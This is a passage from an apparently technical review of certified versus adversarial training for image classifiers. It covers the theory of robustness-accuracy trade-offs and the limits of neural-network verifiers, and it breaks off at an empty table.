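Kaulen and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in IBP and CROWN-IBP to the loss on clean images. Early versions of both methods began training with a large weight on this loss and gradually reduced it. Later work dropped this transition as unnecessary, but Kaulen and colleagues found in their search that it matters. The CROWN-IBP setups also differ in their use of loss fusion, a shortcut that bounds the loss directly instead of bounding each class separately. The benchmark used it, but Kaulen and colleagues left it out on CIFAR-10 because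 results were generally better without it.

Coding errors can distort the split, as can poor tuning. Mao and colleagues found faults in how published implementations handled batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales values by their average and spread over a batch of training pictures. Some code computed these statistics from only part of the batch, and some changed them within a single training step. After repairing the faults and tuning the settings, they raised IBP's clean accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 0.3 from the published 97.67% to 98.54%. This cuts IBP's certifiability part, the gap to the PGD network's 99.43%, by about half, from 1.76 to 0.89 points.

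Subtracting accuracies across two code bases is therefore risky. However, when Kaulen and colleagues retrained published configurations of MTL-IBP, SABR and IBP for CIFAR-10 in their own library, the clean accuracies came within one point of the originals at both radii. A difference in code is thus unlikely to explain why SABR's certifiability part at 2/255 fell from the benchmark's 10.81 points to 6.71. Their batch size may have hurt the results, though. They trained on batches of 512 pictures to make better use of their hardware, although preliminary tests had shown that large batches hurt certified training.

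Choosing settings on the test pictures, by contrast, inflates the results, because with 300 trials some settings will do well on those particular pictures by chance. Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10, choosing settings on a fifth of the training pictures set aside for validation, and only then used the test set. The front chosen on test pictures was better than the front chosen on validation pictures for every method at 2/255, and in most cases at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well certified networks perform on new pictures. Setting pictures aside can also leave fewer to train on, which may explain some of the drop.

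The search also trained each configuration only once, so a configuration could reach the front because of a lucky random start. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected configurations from three random starts, some did worse than others they had appeared to match. The standard deviation across starts was at most 0.5 points, and they treat only differences from earlier results larger than this as meaningful.

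The direction of the bias in the split depends on how much tuning the adversarial baseline received. If only the certifiable networks benefited from selection on test images, their clean accuracy is too high and the certifiability part too small. If both kinds benefited equally, the effect would roughly cancel out. Neither Kaulen and colleagues nor Mao and colleagues gave adversarial training a comparable search over the trade-off between clean and attacked accuracy. The four baselines at 8/255 are isolated points on a trade-off curve that none of these comparisons traced, and a proper search could only move that curve outwards.

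### Network size and training data

Comparing two training methods on the same network, CNN7, is fair to both, but it leaves out any accuracy that both lose because the network is small. Training compute doesn't explain why certified methods still use small networks. If PGD takes M steps per batch, adversarial training takes about M + 1 times as much compute as standard training, and MTL-IBP, a certified method, takes about M + 2 times as much.

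Verification takes much more computation. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues needed an average of 47 seconds per picture for MTL-IBP networks, so testing one network on all 10,000 pictures took about five and a half days on a GPU. In the worst case, the time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Memory is also a limit. On CIFAR-10, α,β-CROWN could process only half as many subproblems at once for a wider or deeper network as for CNN7. On TinyImageNet, the number fell from 1,024 to 16. Deeper networks are also harder to train, because the error of interval bounds grows exponentially with the number of layers.

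These limits suggest a third part of the loss. Take a large standard network, a large adversarially trained one, and the two robust CNN7 networks:

A(large standard) − A(small certifiable) = [A(large standard) − A(large adversarial)] + [A(large adversarial) − A(small adversarial)] + [A(small adversarial) − A(small certifiable)]

The first bracket is the robustness part for large networks. The middle bracket is the architectural part, the clean accuracy an adversarially trained network loses by being as small as a certifiable one. A comparison that uses CNN7 throughout can't measure this loss. The last bracket is the certifiability part, as before.

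The architectural part is at most 21.05 points at 8/255 with this baseline, because the EDAC network already labels 78.95% of pictures correctly and no network can exceed 100%. At 2/255, it is at most 10.82 points. The true values must be lower, since no classifier is perfect. The limit is higher for robust accuracy, where a larger network could in principle gain up to 57.52 points at 8/255, because the EDAC network's accuracy under attack is 42.48%.

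The architectural part of the accuracy gap counts as a loss to proof only if the need for a proof is what keeps certifiable networks small. That would be the case if a larger network could not be verified, or if interval bounds ruined its training. If researchers use CNN7 mainly because everyone else does, a better choice of architecture could recover some of the lost accuracy.

Kaulen and colleagues tested this on a modest scale at 2/255. They repeated their search with CNN5 and CNN9, which have two fewer and two more layers than CNN7, and with versions of CNN7 that have half or twice as many filters per convolutional layer. The wide CNN7 did very well across the whole range of trade-offs, so the standard CNN7 is not always the best size. But with SABR, the standard CNN7 supplied more than half of the combined front, mostly at high certified accuracy, and CNN5 supplied one network each for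 MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP. The time limit for verification was only 300 seconds per image, which may have favoured small networks. All of these architectures are close to CNN7 in size, so the experiment doesn't show what a much larger certifiable network could do.

Training data must also be held equal. The CIFAR-10 networks compared so far were trained on the same 50,000 images, with random flips and crops. RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by their accuracy under attack, allows any architecture and extra training data. The difference in clean accuracy between a RobustBench entry and a certifiable CNN7 would therefore combine the effects of network size, training data and certified training. Separating these effects would also require training the large architecture on the original 50,000 images and CNN7 with the extra images.

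### What a fair comparison reports

None of the comparisons above controls for everything. A fair one would report:

- the radius in training and in testing, and the same attack on every network;
- clean and attacked accuracy for the best available adversarial training method, at several training radii;
- a front of clean and certified accuracy for each certified method, with the same search budget for the adversarial baseline;
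- settings chosen on validation pictures, and averages over several random starts;
- the verifier and its time limit per picture;
- the architecture and training data of every network, with at least one larger adversarially trained network to estimate the architectural part.

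## How much accuracy must any robust classifier give up?

Even a perfectly fair comparison measures only the accuracy that today's training methods lose. On CIFAR-10, the part due to robustness was 2.60 points at a radius of 2/255 and 12.56 at 8/255. A better method might avoid these losses, unless changes within the radius can make pictures of different classes identical or an attacker can reverse the details that best reveal the class. In either case, no robust classifier could match the best standard one, however much data and computing power went into its training.

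### A task in which robustness costs accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which such a loss is unavoidable. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and consists of one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature is a random number from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

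Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A classifier that reads only x₁ is right 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time, but averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise. The average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean of 0.03 or −0.03 is three standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

An adversary who can change every feature by up to 0.06, which is twice η, can shift each weak feature by that amount against the label. This changes the feature's mean from 0.03 to −0.03, so the average of the weak features has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time. A change of 0.06 can't turn the strong feature x₁ from 1 into −1, so the classifier that reads only x₁ keeps its 95% accuracy under attack.

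Could a cleverer mix of features reach 99% on clean inputs and still be mostly robust? Tsipras and colleagues proved that it could not. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the radius is at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

For p = 0.95, the factor p / (1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

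Of 10,000 inputs, x₁ is wrong on about 500. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most 100 mistakes, so it must get at least 400 of those 500 inputs right, which means following the weak features over x₁ at least 80% of the time. The attack makes the weak features contradict x₁ in the 9,500 inputs where x₁ is right. These altered inputs look exactly like unaltered inputs from the other class whose x₁ is wrong, so the classifier again follows the weak features at least 80% of the time and gets at least 7,600 of them wrong. In the remaining 500 inputs, x₁ and the weak features now both indicate the wrong label. The classifier therefore classifies at most 1,900 of the 10,000 attacked inputs correctly, or 19%.

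This argument applies to every classifier, including one built from the exact probabilities, so more training data can't remove the trade-off. In this task, reaching 95% robust accuracy lowers clean accuracy by nearly five points.

Photographs may not resemble this task. Tsipras and colleagues looked for a similar pattern on MNIST using linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. The standard classifier used even features that were weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored every feature below a certain correlation. Standard training on only the stronger features also produced a robust classifier. Adding weaker features raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness. These results fit the theory, but the same tradeoff might not hold for deep networks, which can combine features in more ways.

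The most robust classifier in the constructed task has the same accuracy with and without an attack, whereas the PGD-trained CNN7's accuracy falls from 78.71% to 35.93% under attack at 8/255. Even after adversarial training, the network evidently still relies on some features that an attacker can reverse.

### The distance between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that image datasets do not force a trade-off. They prove that if inputs with different labels are always more than 2ε apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust at radius ε.

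The classifier measures the distance from an input to each class and picks the nearest class. A class here contains every possible input with that label, including those nobody has collected. An input from class y is at distance 0 from its own class and more than 2ε from all others. After a change of at most ε, it is at most ε from its own class and more than ε from the others, so the classifier still picks y.

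Yang and colleagues then measured the distances in four datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains larger photographs in nine broad classes. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two training pictures with different labels, and the smallest between a test picture and a training picture with a different label. Colour values run from 0 to 1, and 8/255 is about 0.031.

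| Dataset | Radius ε | Distance needed (2ε) | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

On CIFAR-10, the two closest training pictures with different labels differ by 54 brightness steps in some colour value, while a classifier needs a gap of only 16 to be robust on both at a radius of 8/255. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few bad examples, such as three photographs that appear twice in Restricted ImageNet, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog.

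A larger radius requires a larger distance between images with different labels. On MNIST, a radius of 0.3 requires a distance of 0.6, and the digits are farther apart than that. A radius of 0.4 requires 0.8, but at least one pair of training digits with different labels is closer than that, so no classifier can be both correct and robust on the two of them.

Separation alone does not show that an ordinary network could represent such a classifier. To test this, Yang and colleagues included the test pictures in the training data. On CIFAR-10, a large network then reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% attacked accuracy at 8/255, so some setting of its weights is both accurate and apparently robust on these 10,000 test pictures. The earlier split defined S and R as the highest clean accuracies on the test set without and with robustness. For this network, the unavoidable loss S − R is practically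 zero.

But a network that has memorised the test pictures may do badly on others, and the distances measured between collected pictures may not hold for others either. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't prove perfect accuracy and robustness on every possible picture. Tsipras and colleagues' task shows how misleading such measurements can be.

Suppose we draw 50,000 inputs from that task, with the same numbers as before. The ℓ∞ distance between two inputs is their largest difference in any single feature, and there are 10,000 weak features. A short calculation shows that this distance is practically certain to exceed 4 for every pair with different labels. That is more than thirty times the 0.12 that the separation test requires, which is twice the adversary's radius of 0.06. Yet no classifier can be both 99% accurate and mostly robust on new inputs.

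Yang and colleagues object that the classes in the constructed task aren't truly separated, because normal distributions extend without limit and any combination of weak features can occur with either label. They add that the bound needs a radius at least as large as the distance between the two class means, while typical radii are far smaller than the distances they measured in real data. They are right about the constructed task, but they measured distances between individual pictures, which can be large even when the class means are very close. Their measurements rule out the simplest reason for a trade-off, that test pictures and differently labelled training pictures lie within reach of each other, but networks may still get part of their accuracy from many weak, reversible features.

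Human vision gives another reason to think that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, point out that researchers usually choose changes too small for people to notice, so a person who labels pictures correctly is also robust. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, noting that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. If so, human vision shows only that a robust classifier can be as accurate as a person, and a network that is more accurate than people might have to give up the excess to become robust.

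### Too few training pictures

Yang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 suggest that adversarial training nearly finds a classifier that is both accurate and robust, but only on the training pictures. Their adversarially trained network classified 99.84% of the training pictures correctly when they were clean and 93.45% under attack. On the test pictures, its accuracy was 83.51% clean and 43.51% under attack. The standard network fitted the training pictures perfectly and reached 93.81% on clean test pictures. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in generalising from the training pictures to new ones.

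Adversarial training can make this step harder, although every perturbed picture comes with a correct label. Raghunathan and colleagues showed with a small regression problem that adding correct examples can increase error, even when the true rule is perfectly robust and the data contain no noise.

The task is to learn three weights for predicting a number from three inputs. Suppose the true weights are 2, 0 and 5. A single training example, (0, 0, 1) with the value 5, determines the third weight but not the other two. Among all the weights that fit, the learning method picks those with the smallest sum of squares, which are 0, 0 and 5, so only the first weight is wrong.

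Adding a correct example, (1, 1, 0) with the value 2, forces the first two weights to add up to 2. The smallest such weights are both 1. The first weight is now closer to the truth, but the second, which had been right by luck, is now wrong. Whether the predictions improve depends on how much each input varies. If the second input has ten times the variance of the first, the average squared error rises from 2² · 1 = 4 to 1² · 1 + 1² · 10 = 11.

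In general, Raghunathan and colleagues found that such harm requires both that the data still leave some weights undetermined and that the method set those weights in a way that suits the task badly. The harm disappears if the training examples cover every direction in which inputs can vary. It also disappears if all directions matter equally for the error, because the method's bias toward small weights then matches what the error measures.

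More data should therefore reduce the loss. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and standard training shrank as they added labelled images. They take this as a sign that the gap might vanish with infinite data, although it could also level off above zero.

Tsipras and colleagues report the opposite trend. In their experiments, adversarial training on few images sometimes improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, and the loss appeared only as the training set grew. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10. The two findings may be compatible if the loss grows at first and then shrinks, but the experiments also used different settings. Neither set of experiments can show what happens with far more data than the datasets contain.

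Additional pictures may help even without labels. In robust self-training, a standard network learns from the labelled pictures and then labels a large unlabelled collection. A second network trains on both sets, with perturbations, and the added labels keep its predictions on ordinary pictures close to the standard network's accurate ones. For noiseless linear regression, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this removes the trade-off, giving a model that is at least as accurate as standard training produces and as robust as possible. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), an earlier version of the argument, reports that self-training also eliminates most of the trade-off on a simple staircase-shaped curve.

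Raghunathan and colleagues found that self-training with unlabelled pictures from a larger collection improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 over plain adversarial training. This held for every number of labelled pictures they tried, and the gains were largest when labels were scarce. Yang and colleagues note that a gap to standard training remains, especially without the unlabelled pictures. In their own tests with only labelled pictures, the method's clean accuracy was at most 85.49%, while standard networks reached more than 93.8%.

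The regression proofs assume that a perfectly accurate and robust rule exists. They can explain why training fails to find such a rule, but they are not evidence that one exists for photographs.

### A limit from ambiguous pictures

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, put a number on the unavoidable loss. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on a task. It is above zero if the same picture can belong to different classes, as when a small, blurred photograph of an animal's back could show either a cat or a dog. If such a picture shows a cat 80% of the time, the best answer is "cat", and it is wrong 20% of the time. Averaged over all pictures, this gives

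Bayes error = average of [ 1 − probability of the most likely class, given the picture ]

To model robustness, Zhang and Sun spread the label of each picture evenly over its perturbation ball. This is a convolution, the same kind of operation that blurs an image. Wherever the balls of a cat and a dog overlap, the label becomes ambiguous, even if neither original picture was. Zhang and Sun proved that this smoothing never lowers the Bayes error. On two artificial datasets with two-dimensional inputs and a radius of 0.15, it raised the error from 8.54% to 9.24% and from 5.39% to 9.66%. In the second dataset, it also changed which class was more likely in the central region. A classifier that follows the smoothed data there mislabels unmodified inputs, so it gives up clean accuracy for robustness.

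A classifier that is right everywhere in the ball around a picture is also right at a random point in that ball. Its robust accuracy can therefore be no higher than 100% minus the Bayes error of the smoothed data.

Zhang and Sun tighten the limit with a further step. They treat as lost every smoothed input that lies close to the boundary between classes, on the grounds that its own ball crosses the boundary:

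lost share = (smoothed inputs in the boundary zone) + (inputs outside it that the best classifier still gets wrong)

For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the paper estimates the lost share at 32.51%, so no classifier's certified accuracy could exceed 67.49%. The paper's own certifiably trained network reached 60.12%, and the MTL-IBP network reached 64.41%, only 3.08 points below the limit. Although the title refers to certified accuracy, the derivation doesn't use a verifier or a particular type of network, so if the limit is right, it applies to the true robust accuracy of every classifier.

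A simple task suggests that a robust classifier does not always have to give up accuracy. Suppose that every input of class A is 0, every input of class B is 2.5, and the radius is 1. A classifier with its boundary at 1.25 has a robust accuracy of 100%, because a perturbation can raise a class A input to no more than 1 and reduce a class B input to no less than 1.5.

Smoothing spreads class A evenly from −1 to 1 and class B evenly from 1.5 to 3.5. The formula widens both ranges by the radius once more, to −2 to 2 and 0.5 to 4.5, and takes their overlap, from 0.5 to 2, as the boundary zone. A quarter of each class's smoothed inputs fall into this zone, so the formula puts the limit on accuracy at 75%, although 100% is possible.

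The error comes from using the radius twice. After an attacker has moved an input by up to ε, the formula requires it to withstand another change of up to ε, which is not part of the definition of robustness. In this example, the formula gives zero loss only if the classes are at least 3ε apart, although 2ε is enough to avoid any loss. Its results can therefore be too low, but this example doesn't show by how much for photographs.

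The CIFAR-10 figure also depends on how Zhang and Sun estimated the distribution of pictures. They had an exact formula for each class in one of the two-dimensional datasets. For the other, and for photographs, they used kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability around each known input and adds up the bumps. Because each picture has 3,072 colour values, the known pictures are very far apart, and the width of the bumps largely determines how much the classes overlap. Zhang and Sun do not report how the limit changes with that width.

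They do respond to the objection that real classes are well separated. They argue that some ambiguity is inevitable because taking and compressing a photograph loses information, and that people who relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures disagreed on more than a third of them. But ambiguity in the original pictures lowers the accuracy of standard networks too. It adds to the accuracy lost to robustness only if changes within the radius make more pictures ambiguous, and people who agree about a photograph would presumably still agree after a change of two brightness steps.

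A companion paper, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), examines a weaker requirement, probabilistic robustness, under which a classifier may fail on a small part of the ball. The resulting limit on accuracy corresponds to full robustness within a much smaller ball. By this analysis, much of the unavoidable loss comes from requiring robustness at every point in the ball.

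### Testing the limit against trained networks

The limit of 67.49% should hold for every classifier, so adversarially trained networks can be used to test it. The CNN7 that Mao and colleagues trained with PGD had an attacked accuracy of 72.41% at 2/255, 4.92 points above the limit. With 10,000 test pictures, the standard error is about 0.45 points, so sampling error can't explain the difference.

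The limit could still be correct if AutoAttack missed an adversarial example for at least 492 of the test pictures. Complete verification would show whether it did, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten pictures for this network.

It is more likely that the limit is too low than that AutoAttack missed 492 pictures, especially since the formula is known to give values that are too low on a simple task. On the MTL-IBP network at the same radius, the attack and the verifier both failed on 328 pictures, so the attack missed at most that many. The equivalent figure was 64 for the certifiably trained MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested. Both networks had certified training, which may make attacks more reliable as well as proofs easier, so an attack could miss more pictures on the PGD network.

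Even a correct limit on robust accuracy would not determine how much clean accuracy a robust classifier must lose. A classifier that is robust on 67% of pictures could in principle label 95% of unmodified pictures correctly. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues links the two accuracies, but only for the task they constructed.

### Whether the measured loss is too high

By the earlier formula, the robustness part is (S − R) + (a − s). It therefore overstates the unavoidable accuracy loss, S − R, if adversarial training falls further short of its best possible result than standard training does.

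At 8/255, this is probably the case. For their large CIFAR-10 network, Yang and colleagues measured a robustness part of 93.81 − 83.51 = 10.30 points. They then replaced PGD training with TRADES, which trains on clean pictures and penalises differences between the network's outputs for a clean picture and its perturbed version. They also added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to improve generalisation. Clean accuracy rose from 83.51% to 86.43%, and attacked accuracy rose from 43.51% to 49.01%.

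Dropout raised the standard network's clean accuracy by only 0.06 points, to 93.87%, so the robustness part fell from 10.30 points to 7.44. About 2.9 points of the original loss were therefore due to the training method. These results come from single runs with a ten-step PGD attack, but Yang and colleagues drew similar conclusions with a stronger kind of attack. The improvement came without additional images, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that adding images helps further.

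The remaining 7.44 points could still include a loss that no robust classifier can avoid, but no proof or measurement so far shows how large that loss is. Distances between collected pictures can't rule it out, and the Bayes-error limit doesn't reliably show that it exists.

At 2/255, the measured part is only 2.60 points, and it may be either too high or too low an estimate of the unavoidable cost. Standard training of CNN7 also falls short of what is possible on CIFAR-10, since the larger standard network of Yang and colleagues is 2.54 points more accurate. If better standard networks gain their extra accuracy from features that an attacker can reverse, the unavoidable cost could be larger than the measured one.

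## Can an adversarially trained network be proved robust afterwards?

If a verifier could certify the PGD-trained CNN7 on as many test images as it can the MTL-IBP network, the MTL-IBP network would be unnecessary, and no accuracy would be lost to the need for a proof. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the verifier would have to certify 64.41% of the test images. The PGD-trained network withstands attacks on 72.41%, so the verifier would have to succeed on about eight in nine of those. At 8/255, using the EDAC network instead of the PGD-trained one, it would have to succeed on about five in six of the images on which the network withstands attacks.

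### Verification results

Today's verifiers fall far short of this. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues could not certify any of the first ten test pictures for the PGD network. The same was true of all ten of their adversarially trained networks, including the two for MNIST at a radius of 0.1, which have an attacked accuracy of about 99%. Ten pictures are a small sample, though, and a verifier that could certify 26% of all pictures would still fail on all ten about one time in twenty.

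*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports a larger test, on the first 500 test pictures of each dataset. The verifier was OVAL, with bounds from α,β-CROWN and a limit of 600 seconds per picture. The adversarially trained networks were CNN7s used as teachers for certifiable networks. ImageNet64 contains 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 1,000 classes. The last column gives the certifiable networks' certified accuracy on the same 500 pictures.

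| Data and radius | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy, first 500 | Certifiable network, first 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.18 | 34.17 | 17.4 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 40.30 | 25.34 | 0.0 | 5.6 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the verifier certified six of the first 500 pictures. The last two columns are the ones to compare, because the first 500 pictures in a test set can be easier or harder than the rest. For instance, the certifiable TinyImageNet network has a certified accuracy of 32.6% on the first 500 but 27.88% on the whole test set.

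TinyImageNet is the exception, with 87 certified pictures. The small radius can't be the whole reason, because the verifier certified nothing on ImageNet64 at the same radius. Training penalized large weights ten times as strongly for the TinyImageNet network as for the ImageNet64 network. Such a penalty pushes many weights towards zero, which makes verification easier. The two datasets differ in other ways too, so the penalty may be only part of the explanation.

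### Unstable neurons and the triangle relaxation

A verifier first computes a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the input z of every ReLU, valid for the whole perturbation ball. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always on and passes its input through unchanged. If u is at most 0, it is always off and outputs 0, and in both cases the verifier can replace it with an exact linear rule. If l is below 0 and u is above 0, the ReLU is unstable, and the verifier has to allow for both states.

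The graph of an unstable ReLU bends at zero, so it isn't a convex set. The triangle relaxation replaces it with the smallest convex region that contains it. For an output h, the region is

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

The first two constraints follow the two linear pieces of the ReLU, and the third is the straight line joining their ends. The area of the triangle is u · |l| / 2, so the relaxation is loosest for neurons whose limits are far from zero on both sides.

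The triangle relaxation is tighter than interval bounds. In the earlier toy network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), IBP could not prove that y is at least 0. Let s = x₁ + x₂, which lies between −2 and 2. With the triangle relaxation, the two ReLU outputs are at most (s + 2)/2 and (2 − s)/2. These bounds add up to 2, so y can't fall below 0.

A small change to the network defeats the triangle as well:

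y = 0.25 + h₁ − h₂, with h₁ = ReLU(s) and h₂ = ReLU(s − 1)

Since h₁ is never smaller than h₂, y is never below 0.25, and the network is safe. But the two relaxations give these lower limits:

- IBP uses only h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≤ 1, so it gives y ≥ −0.75.
- The input of h₂ lies between −3 and 1, so the triangle gives h₂ ≤ (s + 2)/4. The lowest value of y is then at s = 0, with h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.5, which gives y ≥ −0.25.

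The point that spoils the proof does not exist in the real network, where h₂ is 0 at s = 0. Splitting the problem at s = 1, where h₂ switches on, removes it:

- If s is at most 1, h₂ is 0, so y = 0.25 + h₁, which is at least 0.25.
- If s is at least 1, both ReLUs are on, so y = 0.25 + s − (s − 1) = 1.25.

One split proves the property, and for s above 1 it fixes the state of h₁ too.

### Errors over many layers

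Suppose y is the input of another ReLU instead of the output. Its true range is 0.25 to 1.25, so this ReLU is always on. The triangle relaxation places y between −0.25 and 1.75, a range twice as wide, so the verifier treats the ReLU as unstable. It adds a triangle that it wouldn't have needed with exact limits, which widens the limits in the next layer, and so on.

In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) measured a similar effect for interval bounds on MNIST networks. Ordinary interval bounds overestimated the number of unstable neurons in the third layer by 128.5% compared with an exact verifier's bounds. An improved version, which cancels terms that pass through ReLUs known to be on, was off by less than 0.4% in the first two layers but by up to 36.8% in the third.

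Adversarial training does little to prevent this, because its loss depends only on the network's output for the pictures that PGD finds. Many neurons can switch on and off within the ball without raising that loss if their effects cancel out, like those of h₁ and h₂. The verifier has to prove that the effects cancel out, but the triangle relaxation loses this information because it treats each neuron separately.

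Splitting restores it, but each unstable neuron that is split can double the number of cases. A verifier that settled 1,000 cases per second would need about 1,000 seconds to check every combination for just 20 neurons. Branch and bound can handle far more than 20 because it drops a case as soon as the lower limit for y is above zero, often long before it has split every neuron. If the limits are too loose to settle cases early, the search keeps splitting until time runs out.

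### The convex relaxation barrier

In 2019, most fast verifiers relaxed each layer of a network separately, and researchers competed to make them tighter or faster. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that this approach has a limit, because no convex relaxation of a single ReLU is tighter than the triangle relaxation. Some verifiers solved a dual problem, which turns the search for the worst input into a search for the best lower bound. Salman and colleagues proved that these methods can't do better than the triangle relaxation either.

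They then computed how good the best possible method of this kind would be by solving linear programs for the limits of every neuron and then for the output. This took over 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. For comparison, they ran an exact verifier, which treats the state of each unstable ReLU as a yes-or-no variable, for up to one hour per image.

The table shows results for an MNIST network with only two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The accuracies are 100% minus the error rates in the paper. The "upper limit" is the share of digits for which the exact verifier found no adversarial example, and the last column is the share it left undecided. COAP is the older certified training method mentioned earlier.

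| Training | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified, best triangle method | Certified, exact verifier | Upper limit | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.05 | 97.95 | 2.05 | 5.96 | 46.63 | 40.67 |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 98.47 | 89.96 | 94.22 | 95.82 | 1.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 98.38 | 76.71 | 88.62 | 93.89 | 5.27 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 96.67 | 38.41 | 65.63 | 83.75 | 18.12 |
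| COAP | 0.1 | 95.91 | 82.76 | 85.55 | 85.55 | 0.00 |

For the adversarially trained network at a perturbation radius of 0.1, a relaxation that needs much less computation certified 28.66% of digits. The best triangle method raised this by less than ten points and still fell 45 points short of the upper limit. Salman and colleagues called this the convex relaxation barrier. The exact verifier did much better, but it left 18.12% of digits undecided, even though the network had only 200 neurons and the verifier had an hour per digit.

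Networks were easier to verify after adversarial training than after standard training. At a radius of 0.05, the exact verifier left 40.67% of digits undecided for the standard network and 5.27% for the adversarially trained one. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is because adversarial training pushes many weights to zero or close to it. In a purely linear network, the most an attack can change the output is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, so adversarial training has the same effect as a penalty on that sum. They found that adversarial training also pushed weights toward zero in ReLU networks, but too weakly to make exact verification fast.

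In this small example, the need for a proof reduces clean accuracy only slightly. At 0.1, the COAP network's clean accuracy is 0.76 points lower than the adversarially trained network's, but its true robust accuracy, 85.55%, is higher than the maximum possible for the other network. Salman and colleagues also note that the barrier applies only to a network that is already trained, because training can adapt a network to a loose relaxation, as IBP training does.

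Researchers have since found several ways past the barrier. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one neuron at a time, but uses a tighter relaxation than the triangle. A fast verifier using it did better than the best possible triangle method. MN-BaB uses multi-neuron bounds, which limit the outputs of several neurons together. In the toy network, the joint constraint h₂ ≤ h₁ would prove without a split that y is at least 0.25.

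Current branch-and-bound verifiers pass linear bounds through the network and add constraints, including those from earlier splits, to tighten the bounds in each case. They run many cases in parallel on GPUs, and better rules for choosing which neuron to split next reduce the work. Branch and bound accounts for most of the MTL-IBP network's certified accuracy at 2/255, yet verifiers of the same kind proved almost nothing about the adversarially trained CNN7s on CIFAR-10. Progress since 2019 has mostly helped with networks whose training already kept the bounds fairly tight.

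### Training for stable neurons

Adversarial training may need only a small addition to make its networks verifiable. Xiao and colleagues tested this on MNIST at a radius of 0.1, using a small network with two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 100 neurons. They added measures one at a time and used an exact verifier each time.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Average solving time (seconds) |
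|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17 | 19.00 | 2,970 |
| + penalty on the sum of absolute weights | 99.00 | 82.17 | 22 |
| + setting very small weights to zero | 98.99 | 89.13 | 12 |
| + removing ReLUs that rarely change state | 98.94 | 91.58 | 6.4 |
| + ReLU-stability loss | 98.68 | 94.33 | 0.5 |

The verifier ran for up to an hour per digit on only the first 100 digits for plain adversarial training, compared with up to two minutes per digit on all 10,000 for the other networks. Most of the improvement came from the penalty on weights, because having fewer non-zero weights makes the verification problem smaller.

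The last measure targets unstable neurons directly. For each ReLU, it adds to the loss

−tanh(1 + u · l)

where l and u are interval bounds on the ReLU's input. If both limits are well above or well below zero, their product is large and positive, and the term is close to −1. If they lie far to either side of zero, the product is large and negative, and the term is close to +1. Training therefore pushes neurons to stay on or off throughout the ball. In a separate test with a heavier weight on this term, the network had only 16% as many unstable neurons and the verifier was 65 times faster, but clean accuracy fell by 1.00 point.

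Together, the measures lowered clean accuracy by 0.49 points and raised certified accuracy from 19% to 94.33%. The final network's accuracy under a PGD attack was 95.13%, so the verifier certified all but 0.80 points of it. On MNIST, then, an adversarially trained network can be proved almost as robust as it appears under attack, provided that training prepares it a little for verification.

On CIFAR-10, the stability loss reduces accuracy much more. All four networks below have the same small architecture and include the other measures, so the differences between them are due to the stability loss alone.

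| Radius | Stability loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
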